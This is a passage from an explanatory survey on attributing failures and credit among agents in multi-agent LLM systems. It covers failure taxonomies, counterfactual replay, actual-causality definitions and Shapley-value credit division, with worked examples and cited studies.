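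Doubtful labels could explain the low step scores. Researchers can check this by planting faults, because they then know the right answer. In *VERSE* (2026), a model examined 1,354 runs, each with one planted fault. Its first guess at the type of fault was right 62.0% of the time. It named the exact step only 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time, so locating a fault is hard even when the label is certain.

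### Naming the kind of failure

A developer who knows what kind of mistake was made may be able to act on it without knowing the exact step. The best-known list of kinds of mistake is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. They analyzed traces in which a multi-agent system had failed at its task and identified 14 failure modes in three categories, roughly poor specification, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking or stopping. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers also set up a language model to label larger numbers of traces.

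Finding one of these modes in a trace does not prove that it caused the failure, because successful runs can contain the same mode. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to runs by agents based on three models. The mode that best separated failed from successful runs was incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong output. With Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones.

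The list also reflects the systems that the Berkeley researchers studied, in which the agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents with different owners and private records. Some of these agents' failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as one agent never discovering what another can do.

### Whether there is a single culprit

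Experts often disagree about which agent or step made a run fail. In TraceElephant, the annotators' independent first-round labels had a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is good and anything below 0.667 is too low to rely on. In Who&When, the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Both teams then discussed the unclear cases until everyone agreed on one label per run, but other labels may also have been defensible.

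*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run often has no single decisive step. A task can have several good solutions, and the step that seems to have caused the failure depends on which solution the judge has in mind. Other failures have more than one cause. When either of two commands would have caused the harm alone, the method in *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) gives each sender a degree of responsibility of one half. When causation is diffuse and no step is decisive, Reid and colleagues hold that only the participating agents as a group can be given as the cause.

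A run can also lack a decisive step because the agent did too little. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failures by a single customer-service agent whose task was to bring a database into the right state. After each change the agent made, they checked whether the correct actions could still reach that state. Only 66 failures (11.1%) contained a change that put the goal out of reach. In the others, the agent stopped too early, and the label marks where it stopped. That is usually at the end of the run, so always choosing the last step scored between 67% and 96% on most of their sets of runs. The share of failures in which a change put the goal out of reach varied widely, reaching 87.4% for a different agent on telecom tasks.

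The main defense of naming one step is practical. Chen and colleagues see attribution as part of debugging, meant to find something a developer can repair. Wang and colleagues, who present DCFA, likewise call the decisive error the "most actionable point" for a repair. If the aim is repair, the step doesn't have to be the only cause, and a benchmark with one label per run can still be useful.

This is a fair defense, but neither definition selects the most useful repair. In the bridge report, the earliest-error definition points to the research agent, although a stricter verifier might also catch other agents' mistakes next week. It is also largely unknown whether attributions lead to better repairs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this, which would require correcting the steps their method identifies and rerunning the agents. The practical defense is even weaker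 when the goal is to decide who pays for the damage. That requires a way to divide responsibility, such as Shapley values, because blaming one agent would excuse every other contributor.

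## Replaying a run to test what caused the outcome

Before dividing responsibility among agents, an investigator has to establish which of them caused the outcome. The usual test in law is the but-for test, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Replaying the run is one way to apply this test.

The but-for test fails in the three-agent example when all three agents work correctly. Under the test, C is a cause of the correct report, because there would be no report without C. But neither retriever is a cause, because if A or B alone had failed, the other would still have supplied the correct lookup that the report needed.

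### Causes that have a backup

Halpern and Pearl proposed a more permissive definition in 2001, which lets the investigator run the but-for test under altered circumstances. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give its conditions formally. In plain terms, an action caused an outcome if:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. The investigator can set some other variables so that the outcome depends on the action. Under that setting, the outcome disappears if the action changes. It remains if the action stays as it was, even when the investigator also restores any of the steps in between to their actual values.
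3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

To test A, we set B to "wrong". The report then fails if A is wrong and succeeds if A is right, so A is a cause. The same argument works for B.

Chockler and Halpern then define a degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. A needs one other change (making B wrong), so its degree is 1/2, and so is B's. C needs none, so its degree is 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, which gives each voter a degree of 1/6.

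The three degrees of responsibility for the report add up to 2, so they are not shares of the credit. They also depend on whether the run succeeded. If A and B are both wrong and C works, correcting either lookup would save the report, so A and B each have a degree of 1 for the failure. Having a backup halves a retriever's responsibility for a success but doesn't reduce its responsibility for a failure.

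Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted people's judgments of the players better than a simple counterfactual model did. Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, because it depends on what an agent knew. If only one of ten marksmen has live bullets and none of them knows which, that marksman's responsibility for the prisoner's death is 1 and the others' is 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

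*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets the investigator hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. The investigator therefore cannot set B to "wrong", so neither A nor B is a cause alone, and together they form one joint cause. Unlike the 2001 version, this version distinguishes cases where either action was enough from cases where both were necessary.

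The answer also depends on how much detail the model includes. Suppose C opens note A first and opens note B only if note A is blank. Removing A still doesn't change the outcome, because C would then use note B. But in the actual run, C never opened note B. If the model has a variable for "C used note B", the investigator can hold it at "no" and remove A, and the report fails. This makes A a cause, but not B. Halpern uses a story with the same structure, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock hits it first. With agents, the verdict can therefore depend on whether anyone logged which notes C opened.

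### Changing one action in a recorded run

These definitions need a model that can answer questions about runs that never happened. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes its value from earlier values and a noise term that stands for chance. For a team of agents, the equations have roughly this form:

next state = g(current state, all agents' actions, noise)

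agent's action = h(what the agent knows, noise)

The values of the noise terms determine the whole run. To test what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, the investigator keeps the noise from the actual run, replaces that one action, and recomputes everything after it. In a card game, this means keeping the same shuffle and the same randomness in every player's choices, changing one card that a player played, and letting the other players respond according to their usual policies.

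Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, applied this approach to settings where several agents act over time, each with its own partial information. They argue that existing definitions of causation give wrong answers when agents respond to one another. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Halpern's 2015 definition allows the investigator to hold the assassin's choice fixed at "wine" while moving the antidote to the wine. The victim then survives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

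Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that would have to change to alter the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the altered run. The other actions are only circumstances under which the cause makes a difference. In the story, the assassin's choice is the only cause.

The researchers compared the definitions on 250 card games in which two agents failed to beat two opponents. In most of the six-round games, where the agents take 12 actions, Halpern's definition counted at least two actions as causes when they should have been circumstances, and the but-for test misplaced at least three. Correcting these errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112% in the worst cases, depending on the formula for responsibility. The errors are defined by the researchers' own criterion,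 so the experiment doesn't show that their definition is right, but it does show that the choice of definition can greatly change who looks responsible. Even with their definition, one five-round draw had 19 combinations of causes and circumstances.

### Separating other agents' responses from the environment

Knowing that a different action would have changed the outcome leaves open how it would have done so. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the total effect of an action into a part that travels through the agents' later actions and a part that travels through the environment. Their method compares three runs with the same noise:

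- Y₀ is the outcome of the actual run.
- Y₁ is the outcome when the action changes and everything responds.
- Y₂ is the outcome when all later actions are those from the changed run, but the environment responds as if the original action had been taken.

The total effect is then

Y₁ − Y₀ = (Y₂ − Y₀) + (Y₁ − Y₂)

The first bracket is the effect through the agents, and the second is the effect through the environment. When the noise is uncertain, the method averages over many of its possible values.

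In a simulation of sepsis treatment, an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one failed case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have had about an 82% chance of saving the patient. Of this effect, 45.6% came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterward, and 54.4% from the change in the patient's condition. We can expect a clinician to predict a drug's effect on a patient, but perhaps not the later behavior of an unfamiliar AI. The researchers suggest that leaving out the AI's responses would reduce the clinician's blame for this action to 73.5%.

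The effects of changing two parts of a run separately may not add up to the effect of changing both together. The researchers' second environment is a grid where a language model directs two trained agents to deliver colored objects. In a corridor, an agent loses 40 to 50 points per cell on average if its object is the wrong color, and 10 to 15 if the colors match. In the actual run, one agent takes a pink object through the pink corridor. Changing only the object or only the route makes the colors clash, and the agent loses many more points. Changing both makes little difference, and in one pair of runs the total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0.

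The researchers also tried changing the language model's instruction instead of the agent's choice of object. The total effect was the same, but all of it now went through the agents, because the language model cannot itself move anything in the grid. Many LLM agents likewise act only by sending messages to other agents.

In a larger test, the researchers took 600 failed sepsis treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would very probably have led to success. They measured each action's effect through the AI alone and through the clinician alone. The sum of the two effects differed from the effect through both by up to 95%, so the method uses Shapley values to divide the joint effect. As the simulated clinician trusted the AI more and overrode it less, the clinician's share fell to zero, as expected.

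### Rerunning language models

With language models, the kind of replay that takes the least compute edits one message and keeps everything recorded after it unchanged, as DCFA does. Full re-simulation lets the later agents react to the change, so it measures the total effect.

An investigator can also change what an agent has read while leaving the world as it is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this isolates the direct effect of the agent's history. In the AI Village case, deleting o3's message about the mailing list would leave the empty file in place. Measuring the message's total effect would require restarting from before the file existed.

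Language models choose their words partly at random, so one rerun is weak evidence of what caused an outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the steps before a suspect step, has the model choose that step again, and runs the agent forward many times. It then compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original run.

Rerunning from one step also reruns every later step, which can make a harmless step look like the cause of a failure. Suppose that an agent wrongly decides at step 3 to issue a refund, and that it makes this mistake in 60% of runs. Rerunning from a harmless step 1 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 60%, because the agent makes the step 3 decision again. Rerunning from step 3 has the same effect, but rerunning from step 4, where the agent carries out the refund, leaves the failure rate at 100%. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable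 from zero, which is step 3 in this example. This worked on small artificial models with a known cause, but Shah doesn't report a comparable test on real agents.

The rule is sensitive to the number of reruns. With too few, a real effect at a late step can go unnoticed. With very many, the rule could select a final step that rescues only one run in a hundred. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives a sense of scale. If p and q are the failure rates without and with a change, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about

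7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

reruns of each version. For a system that fails half the time without the change, the numbers are:

| Failure rate with the change | Reruns of each version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17 |
| 30% | 91 |
| 40% | 385 |
| 45% | 1,562 |

Testing every step of a 50-step run for a drop from 50% to 30% would take more than 4,600 reruns, including those without a change. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system that turned a substantial fraction of failed runs into successes on four benchmarks by editing single steps. This is useful for repair, but unchanged reruns are still important because a run that succeeds after an edit might also have succeeded on a second try without one. Rerunning also doesn't guarantee a much better diagnosis. On TraceElephant, re-execution improved step accuracy by only three percentage points.

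### Keeping the luck the same

Both versions of a run would be easier to compare if they used the same random numbers. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and gives each possible next token a score. One way to sample a token is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and pick the token with the highest total. An investigator who saves these numbers can reuse them after changing the prompt. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this with student writing, changing the grade that the text should earn while keeping the result similar to the original.

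*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and picks A. A change to the prompt then raises A's probability to 0.7. Fresh sampling would still produce B 30% of the time, although the change made B less likely. If the model reuses the saved random numbers, it must pick A again. It first picked A because B's random number exceeded A's by less than ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the model now picks A whenever that gap is below ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

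If nobody saved the random numbers used to generate the text, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer values consistent with it. But once two versions of a conversation diverge, the tenth token of one no longer corresponds to the tenth token of the other, and using the same random numbers for both may achieve little. Shah leaves this problem open for agents.

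The rest of the system has to match the original run too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of an agent environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the stream of random numbers, so every copy started at the same wrong place and comparing the copies could not reveal the error. Saving the position removed all the differences.

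The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would also have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, and it is unclear how much such errors would change an LLM agent's behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that researchers replay the unedited run first and report how often it matches the original. An exact match may be impossible with a model on another company's servers. In a small check, one such model reproduced none of four responses, while a model on a system Pakhomov and Nijkamp controlled reproduced all 34.

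### What replay cannot settle

Even perfect replay may not reveal what would have happened in a particular run if an agent had chosen differently. Suppose that an agent can use either of two servers, each of which fails half the time, and the one it uses fails. The other would also have failed if the cause was a shared network fault, but would have worked if exactly one server was down at any moment. Both explanations fit the 50% failure rates, so if every run uses only one server, no number of runs can show which is correct.

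Researchers get around this by making assumptions about the noise. The 2024 sepsis study assumes noise monotonicity, which means that the possible outcomes have an order and that more noise never moves the outcome down that order, whatever the action. Here, both that assumption and the Gumbel method select the shared fault. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis experiments with five other orderings and reached similar conclusions, which supports their choice of ordering but doesn't test the monotonicity assumption. Claims about rates, such as "choosing this step again lowers the failure rate to 60%", don't need such an assumption if the reruns are faithful.

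The computation needed to search for causes also grows quickly. If a run has 20 actions with five alternatives each, there are about three million ways to change four of them. Halpern proved that deciding whether even a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduced the computation by searching promising combinations first. For a ten-card version of the game euchre, an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion simulated steps, while this method found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000. But when the method had to infer the noise, the degrees were often inexact, and more computation could not fix this.

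Many systems cannot be rerun. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools because real ones would issue a refund or send an email on every run. People are harder to replay because they remember the first run and may have learned how it ended. The clinician in the sepsis study was a simulated policy with an adjustable level of trust. In a market or an online debate, investigators would likewise have to model the human participants, and the answer would depend on how well the model predicts what those people would have done.

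## Dividing an outcome among agents with Shapley values

Suppose a client pays $600 for the correct report in the three-agent example. Replay can establish that the report required the writer C and at least one of the retrievers A and B, but not how much of the money each agent earned. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a general rule for dividing a group's achievement among its members, and researchers now use it to divide credit and blame among AI agents.

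The rule imagines the agents joining the team one at a time and credits each with the change in the outcome when it joins. Because that change depends on who joined earlier, an agent's Shapley value is its average over every possible order. Three agents can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival makes the report possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
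| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C has this role in four of the six orders, and A and B each have it in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B, so C earns $400 and each retriever earns $100.

In symbols, let v(S) be the value of the outcome when only the agents in coalition S take part. Here it is 1 if they can produce a correct report and 0 if they can't. With n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is the sum, over every coalition S that does not contain i, of

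[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of agents in S. The second bracket is the change that i makes by joining S. The first is a weight, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains as the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. For A, the only coalition that matters is {C}, with a weight of 1! × 1!/3!, or 1/6.

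Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms, which *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) states in full:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full team minus the value with no agents.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
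- Linearity: if the outcome is the sum of two scores, an agent's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each score.

Linearity is the least obvious of these axioms. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) call it harder to defend than efficiency or the dummy axiom, because two results may depend on each other.

### Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value

Two other common rules divide the same report differently:

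| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.25 |

Leave-one-out compares the full team's result with the result when one agent is missing. It gives A and B no credit because each covers for the other, even though the team can't produce the report without at least one of them.

When agents need each other, leave-one-out has the opposite fault and assigns too much credit. In an example from *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one agent pulls a lever at a cost of 1 so that another can escape and gain 10. The Shapley value gives each agent 4.5 of the joint gain of 9, so the second should pay the first 5.5. But the formula printed in the paper for longer tasks averages the same leave-one-out difference over every coalition, so its result is the same as leave-one-out.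 If neither agent can gain anything alone, that formula gives each agent 9, for a total of 18, which is twice what the pair earned.

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. It averages an agent's contribution over all coalitions of the other agents, weighting each coalition equally. A makes a difference to one of the four coalitions of B and C, and C makes a difference to three of the four coalitions of A and B. The three agents' Banzhaf values add up to $750 for a $600 report.

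The same rules can divide blame if "joining" means correcting one's behavior. When A and B are both wrong and C works, the Shapley value assigns half the blame to A and half to B. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares five rules on a team of four agents that loses points because none of them takes a required action. If one agent's action would have been enough, leave-one-out assigns each of the four agents blame for the whole loss. If the task needs two agents, leave-one-out assigns no blame, since no agent could have fixed the problem alone, while the Banzhaf values add up to one and a half times the loss. Of the five rules, only the Shapley value assigns blame that adds up to exactly the whole loss in every case.

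### What it means to remove an agent

So far a missing agent has contributed nothing, but in practice something may replace it, and the choice of this baseline can change the shares a lot. Suppose a weaker retriever that is right half the time replaces any missing one. If the two replacements fail independently, C has at least one correct note 75% of the time even without A and B, so v({C}) rises from 0 to 0.75. A now adds only 0.25 in the one order where it adds anything, and its share falls to 0.25/6, or about 0.042.

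| What replaces a missing agent | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 1 |
| A retriever that is right half the time, but no writer | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.917 | 1 |
| The agent's own typical performance | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.060 |

The last row uses the earlier success rates of 90% for the retrievers and 95% for the writer. At those rates, a typical run succeeds about 94% of the time, which leaves only about 6 percentage points to divide among the agents. All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same successful run.

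Researchers who explain single models must also choose how to "remove" an input, such as a patient's age. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reviewed 26 explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing*. Some set the input to zero, some use a default value and others average over typical values.

The right baseline for an agent depends on what the investigator wants to know. Silencing the agent tests whether the team needs anyone in that role. Putting a default agent in the role tests whether this agent is better than its replacement. Replacing the agent's action with a safe one, such as having a trading program place no orders, helps measure what its activity added or damaged. Replacing the action with a typical one, drawn from the agent's own policy, helps determine whether its behavior in this run was unusual. An agent that always does its job well gets no credit under this last baseline, however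 much the team depends on it.

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares removing agents from teams of LLM agents with swapping each agent's model for another while keeping its role. In teams where an orchestrator assigned the work, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents, because a team without its orchestrator may not run at all. Swapping models spread the credit much more evenly. The researchers also asked a language model to predict how a team would do without a given agent, which takes far less computation than running the team. On a planning task set in Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success for teams that failed.

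The baseline also matters when the players are one agent's actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) examines a 13-step run in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When the baseline was random actions, almost every step got similar credit, because one mistake could ruin the run. When the baseline was a program that walks straight toward its destination and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because that program would have taken them too.

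### The cost of many coalitions

Three agents form eight coalitions, ten form 1,024 and twenty form more than a million. Each coalition usually needs its own run, or many runs if the agents are language models. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for 18 models on 880 programming problems with only 18 runs per problem. It counts a coalition as successful if any member solves the problem, so the models' individual results determine the result of every coalition. If three models solve a problem, each gets a third of the credit. This shortcut doesn't work when agents respond to one another.

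Investigators usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. They draw a random order, add the agents one at a time, record how each addition changes the outcome, and average each agent's changes over many orders. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Li and colleagues sample coalitions instead, so that each rerun improves the estimates for every agent. They show that the best samples are mostly very small or nearly complete coalitions, which have the largest weights in the formula.

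Sampling error affects rankings more than it affects the values. A and B have equal Shapley values, but a sample of 100 random orders would rank one above the other about 93% of the time. Even if A's value were 0.02 higher, it would take more than 2,000 orders to rank the two correctly 95% of the time. A ranking published without error bars may therefore reflect only which orders were sampled.

Leave-one-out needs only one run per agent, plus one for the full team, and may be enough to find the most important agents. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley rankings, depending on how the researchers intervened on the agents, and it used between a half and a twelfth of the tokens. Changing the top-ranked agents had much the same effect whichever method ranked them. But on an office-work benchmark where two agents had the same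 role, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. The results in *SkillShapley* (2026), which divides credit among the steps of an agent's written instructions, also favor the full calculation. On three tasks, deleting the steps with the highest Shapley values hurt performance faster than deleting those that leave-one-out ranked highest.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents a method that avoids reruns. A language model reads one trace and maps which statements depend on earlier ones, and the method uses this map to work out which sets of agents would have been enough to support the answer. In a medical test with three agents, it needed about 14 model calls per case, compared with 55 for leave-one-out and 96 for exact Shapley values. Its ranking was also closer to the exact one than leave-one-out's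 (0.81 against 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). The agents in this test worked independently, which makes the problem easier. One recurring mistake was overlooking alternative routes to the same answer, so the method might miss the redundancy of A and B.

### Credit as a training signal

Researchers who train teams by reinforcement learning had to divide credit among agents long before LLM agents existed. If every agent receives the same team reward, one that did nothing useful is still rewarded when the others succeed. Difference rewards, which Wolpert and Tumer described in 2001, give each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received with that agent removed or replaced. COMA, a 2018 method by Foerster and colleagues, instead subtracts the average result of the actions the agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

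Shapley-based training methods from 2020 and 2021 compare outcomes with and without an agent across many coalitions and combine the results. *CASI* (2026) applies the idea to individual searches by a language model. Combining these comparisons can help when agents duplicate one another. When two such agents are both right, a difference reward gives each of them zero, so neither has an incentive to keep performing well. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves a similar point for a model that reaches the same solution in several attempts. Leave-one-out can undervalue the solution, while Shapley values divide its value equally among the attempts.

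Some recent methods have "Shapley" in their names but don't compute Shapley values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which trains one language model to act as both a planner and the workers that carry out its subtasks. SHARP calculates a worker's credit by leave-one-out, subtracting the team's score with that worker masked from the team's full score, although the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it as sampling coalitions. The planner gets an average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

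SHARP still improved the team's score on a set of multi-step questions, from 47.0 without these credits to 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for the workers only and 50.8 with both. But the credits would be poor explanations, because the planner's can never be negative. A planner whose bad plan ruined a run gets the same credit as one whose workers made no difference. This does little harm during training, because the planner also receives the team's overall reward.

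The workers' credits have a different problem. After training, 13.0% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, so most had zero. This doesn't show that most workers are useless, because two workers who both found the decisive fact get zero credit, as do two workers who found nothing.

There is also a mathematical reason why a good training signal may not be a good explanation. Li and colleagues prove that Shapley credits push an agent's policy in the same direction on average, whichever baseline they use. The two baselines for the key-and-door run would therefore train the agent in the same average direction, even though they explain the run very differently. Training can also average out errors over thousands of runs, which isn't possible when explaining a single crash.

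Other methods for training language-model teams have another language model divide the credit. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, LLM-MCA has a model read the agents' conversation and assess each contribution, while QLLM has a model write the program that computes the credit. Either method might train a team well, but models were bad at predicting the effect of removing an agent in the Minecraft test, so it would be risky to use their assessments as explanations without checking some of them by reruns.

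### Coalitions that never occur and the order of events

The shares A and C get for a real run depend partly on what C would do with no notes, a situation that may never occur in the real system and that nobody designed C to handle. A language model might refuse to answer, invent a year or recall the right one from its training data. If it recalled the right year 75% of the time, the shares would be the same as with the half-reliable retrievers, and A's would drop to 0.042.

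Every counterfactual concerns something that didn't happen, and leave-one-out misses redundancy because it ignores the smaller coalitions. Including them is therefore reasonable as long as they behave sensibly. If they don't, variants of the Shapley value can restrict which coalitions are considered. Myerson values take account of which agents can communicate, and Owen values treat agents in the same module as a group. Lu and colleagues found that both produced rankings similar to the ordinary Shapley ranking, with average correlations of 0.76 or higher, so the choice of variant seems to matter less than the choice of baseline.

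Another objection is that the formula ignores time, since C joins before at least one of A and B in four of the six orders, even though both always finish before C starts. This objection partly confuses joining with acting, because joining only allows an agent to take part, and the agents taking part can still act in their usual sequence. But Jiang and colleagues point out that the same set of agents can perform differently depending on who speaks first and who receives which message. When the workflow affects performance in this way, v(S) has no definite value until the investigator also fixes the workflow.

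Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2020. These drop the symmetry axiom so that the average can give more weight to orders that fit the known causal structure. C gets all the credit if the average includes only the orders in which A and B join before C. If it includes only those in which C joins first, A and B get half each. The investigator therefore has to decide whether to favor early or late causes, even when the sequence of events is known.

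Causal Shapley values change v(S) instead of the orders. They define v(S) as the outcome that would follow if an investigator set the actions of the agents in S, rather than the average outcome in past runs where those agents happened to act that way. The difference matters when the values come from logs. If A tends to be right on easy questions, the runs where A was right went well partly because the questions were easy, and A gets credit for that. Rerunning the same question with A's answer set by the investigator avoids this problem.

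### Interactions hidden in one number

The shares of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 don't show that A and B can replace each other. Three agents that each added a fixed amount to a quality score, without interacting, could have the same Shapley values. Removing A would then lower the score by 1/6, whereas in the bridge example it doesn't change the outcome.

An agent that duplicates another's work can still earn substantial credit under Shapley values. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives the example of two identical models, either of which is enough alone. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although the team could drop either one without changing the outcome. This contradicts a claim in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, where Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose Shapley values for training LLM teams partly because they think a redundant agent earns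 almost no credit.

The interactions become visible if we write the value of the report as a sum, with a, b and c equal to 1 for agents that take part and 0 for the rest:

v = a·c + b·c − a·b·c

The last term corrects for counting the report twice when both retrievers work. Dividing each term equally among its agents gives the Shapley values again. A gets 1/2 from the first term and loses 1/3 to the last, which leaves 1/6. A's Shapley value combines its usefulness to C and its overlap with B in a single number.

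An interaction index distinguishes the two. For each pair of agents, it measures how much more they add together than they add separately, averaged over coalitions of the other agents. The Shapley version of the index is +1/2 for A and C, +1/2 for B and C, and −1/2 for A and B. Positive values mean the agents need each other, and negative values mean they overlap. But the list of values gets long, since twenty agents form 190 pairs, and groups of three or more can interact too.

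### Fair shares, causes and incentives

The four axioms define a fair division without reference to causation. If C would open note B only when note A is blank, Halpern's definition can count A, but not B, as a cause of the report. A and B still have Shapley values of 1/6 each, because B could have supplied the year. Equal values might be a reasonable way to credit a backup, but they would be misleading as an account of where the year came from.

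Efficiency can also make the shares look more precise than the facts support. If a report needs both a retriever and a writer, the outcome depends entirely on each of them. Giving each agent one half is a sensible way to share a payment, but neither produced half of the success. Degrees of responsibility avoid this problem because they don't have to add up to 1.

A partial reply is to build causation into v(S). Li and colleagues do this by simulating what would have happened in a particular run if some actions had been replaced. They prove that the resulting Shapley values meet four causal criteria, including that actions with no effect on the outcome get no credit. This makes the shares causal, but only relative to the chosen baseline.

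Dividing blame fairly may also reward bad behavior. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom while also guaranteeing that an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that helps the team. In their test, one agent could override another but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the first agent's blame was not lowest when it correctly predicted the other's behavior. They propose a rule with better incentives, but it assigns less blame in total and so explains less of the loss.

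Doron-Arad and Mossel find a similar conflict when an agent can choose how to do a job. Suppose a coding agent can use an existing library, which gives a result worth 1, or write its own code, which gives a result worth 0.1. Assume the first result is entirely due to the library's author. The Shapley value gives the agent nothing for using the library and 0.1 for writing the worse code. Dividing the value equally among everyone who contributes to either version would remove the incentive to write the worse code, since the agent would receive 0.5 for using the library and 0.05 for its own code. But it would also credit the agent with half of a result to which, by assumption, it added nothing.

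## Shapley attribution in simulated economies, markets and working agent teams

The bridge report has eight coalitions and a known formula for success, but a simulated economy may involve hundreds of decisions, and a social network may have over a million accounts. To apply Shapley values to systems this large, researchers have to decide what counts as a player and how to value a coalition, and their choices vary widely.

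### Extreme events in simulations

Tang and colleagues studied three simulations with LLM agents. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, ten agents decide at each step whether to work and how much to consume. In TwinMarket, ten agents buy, sell or hold ten stock indices. In a simulated social network, 20 agents post and react to posts, which shifts their beliefs.

Each simulation has a measure of risk. In the economy, the forecast for each step is that inflation will not change, and the error e is the amount by which it does. The risk is a running average of squared errors:

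new risk = 0.94 × old risk + 0.06 × e²

The market has the same formula for price changes, and the network's risk is the variance of the agents' beliefs. An extreme event occurs when the risk first exceeds a threshold that experts chose.

Each player is a single action rather than an agent. A run of the economy lasted about 34 steps on average, so with ten agents there were about 340 players. To value a coalition, the software reruns the simulation, keeping the coalition's actions as recorded and replacing every other action with a "safe" one. The coalition's value is the resulting risk minus the risk when all actions are safe. Sampling 1,000 random orders of 340 actions takes about 340,000 reruns for one event, which is feasible because the language models make no new decisions in the reruns.

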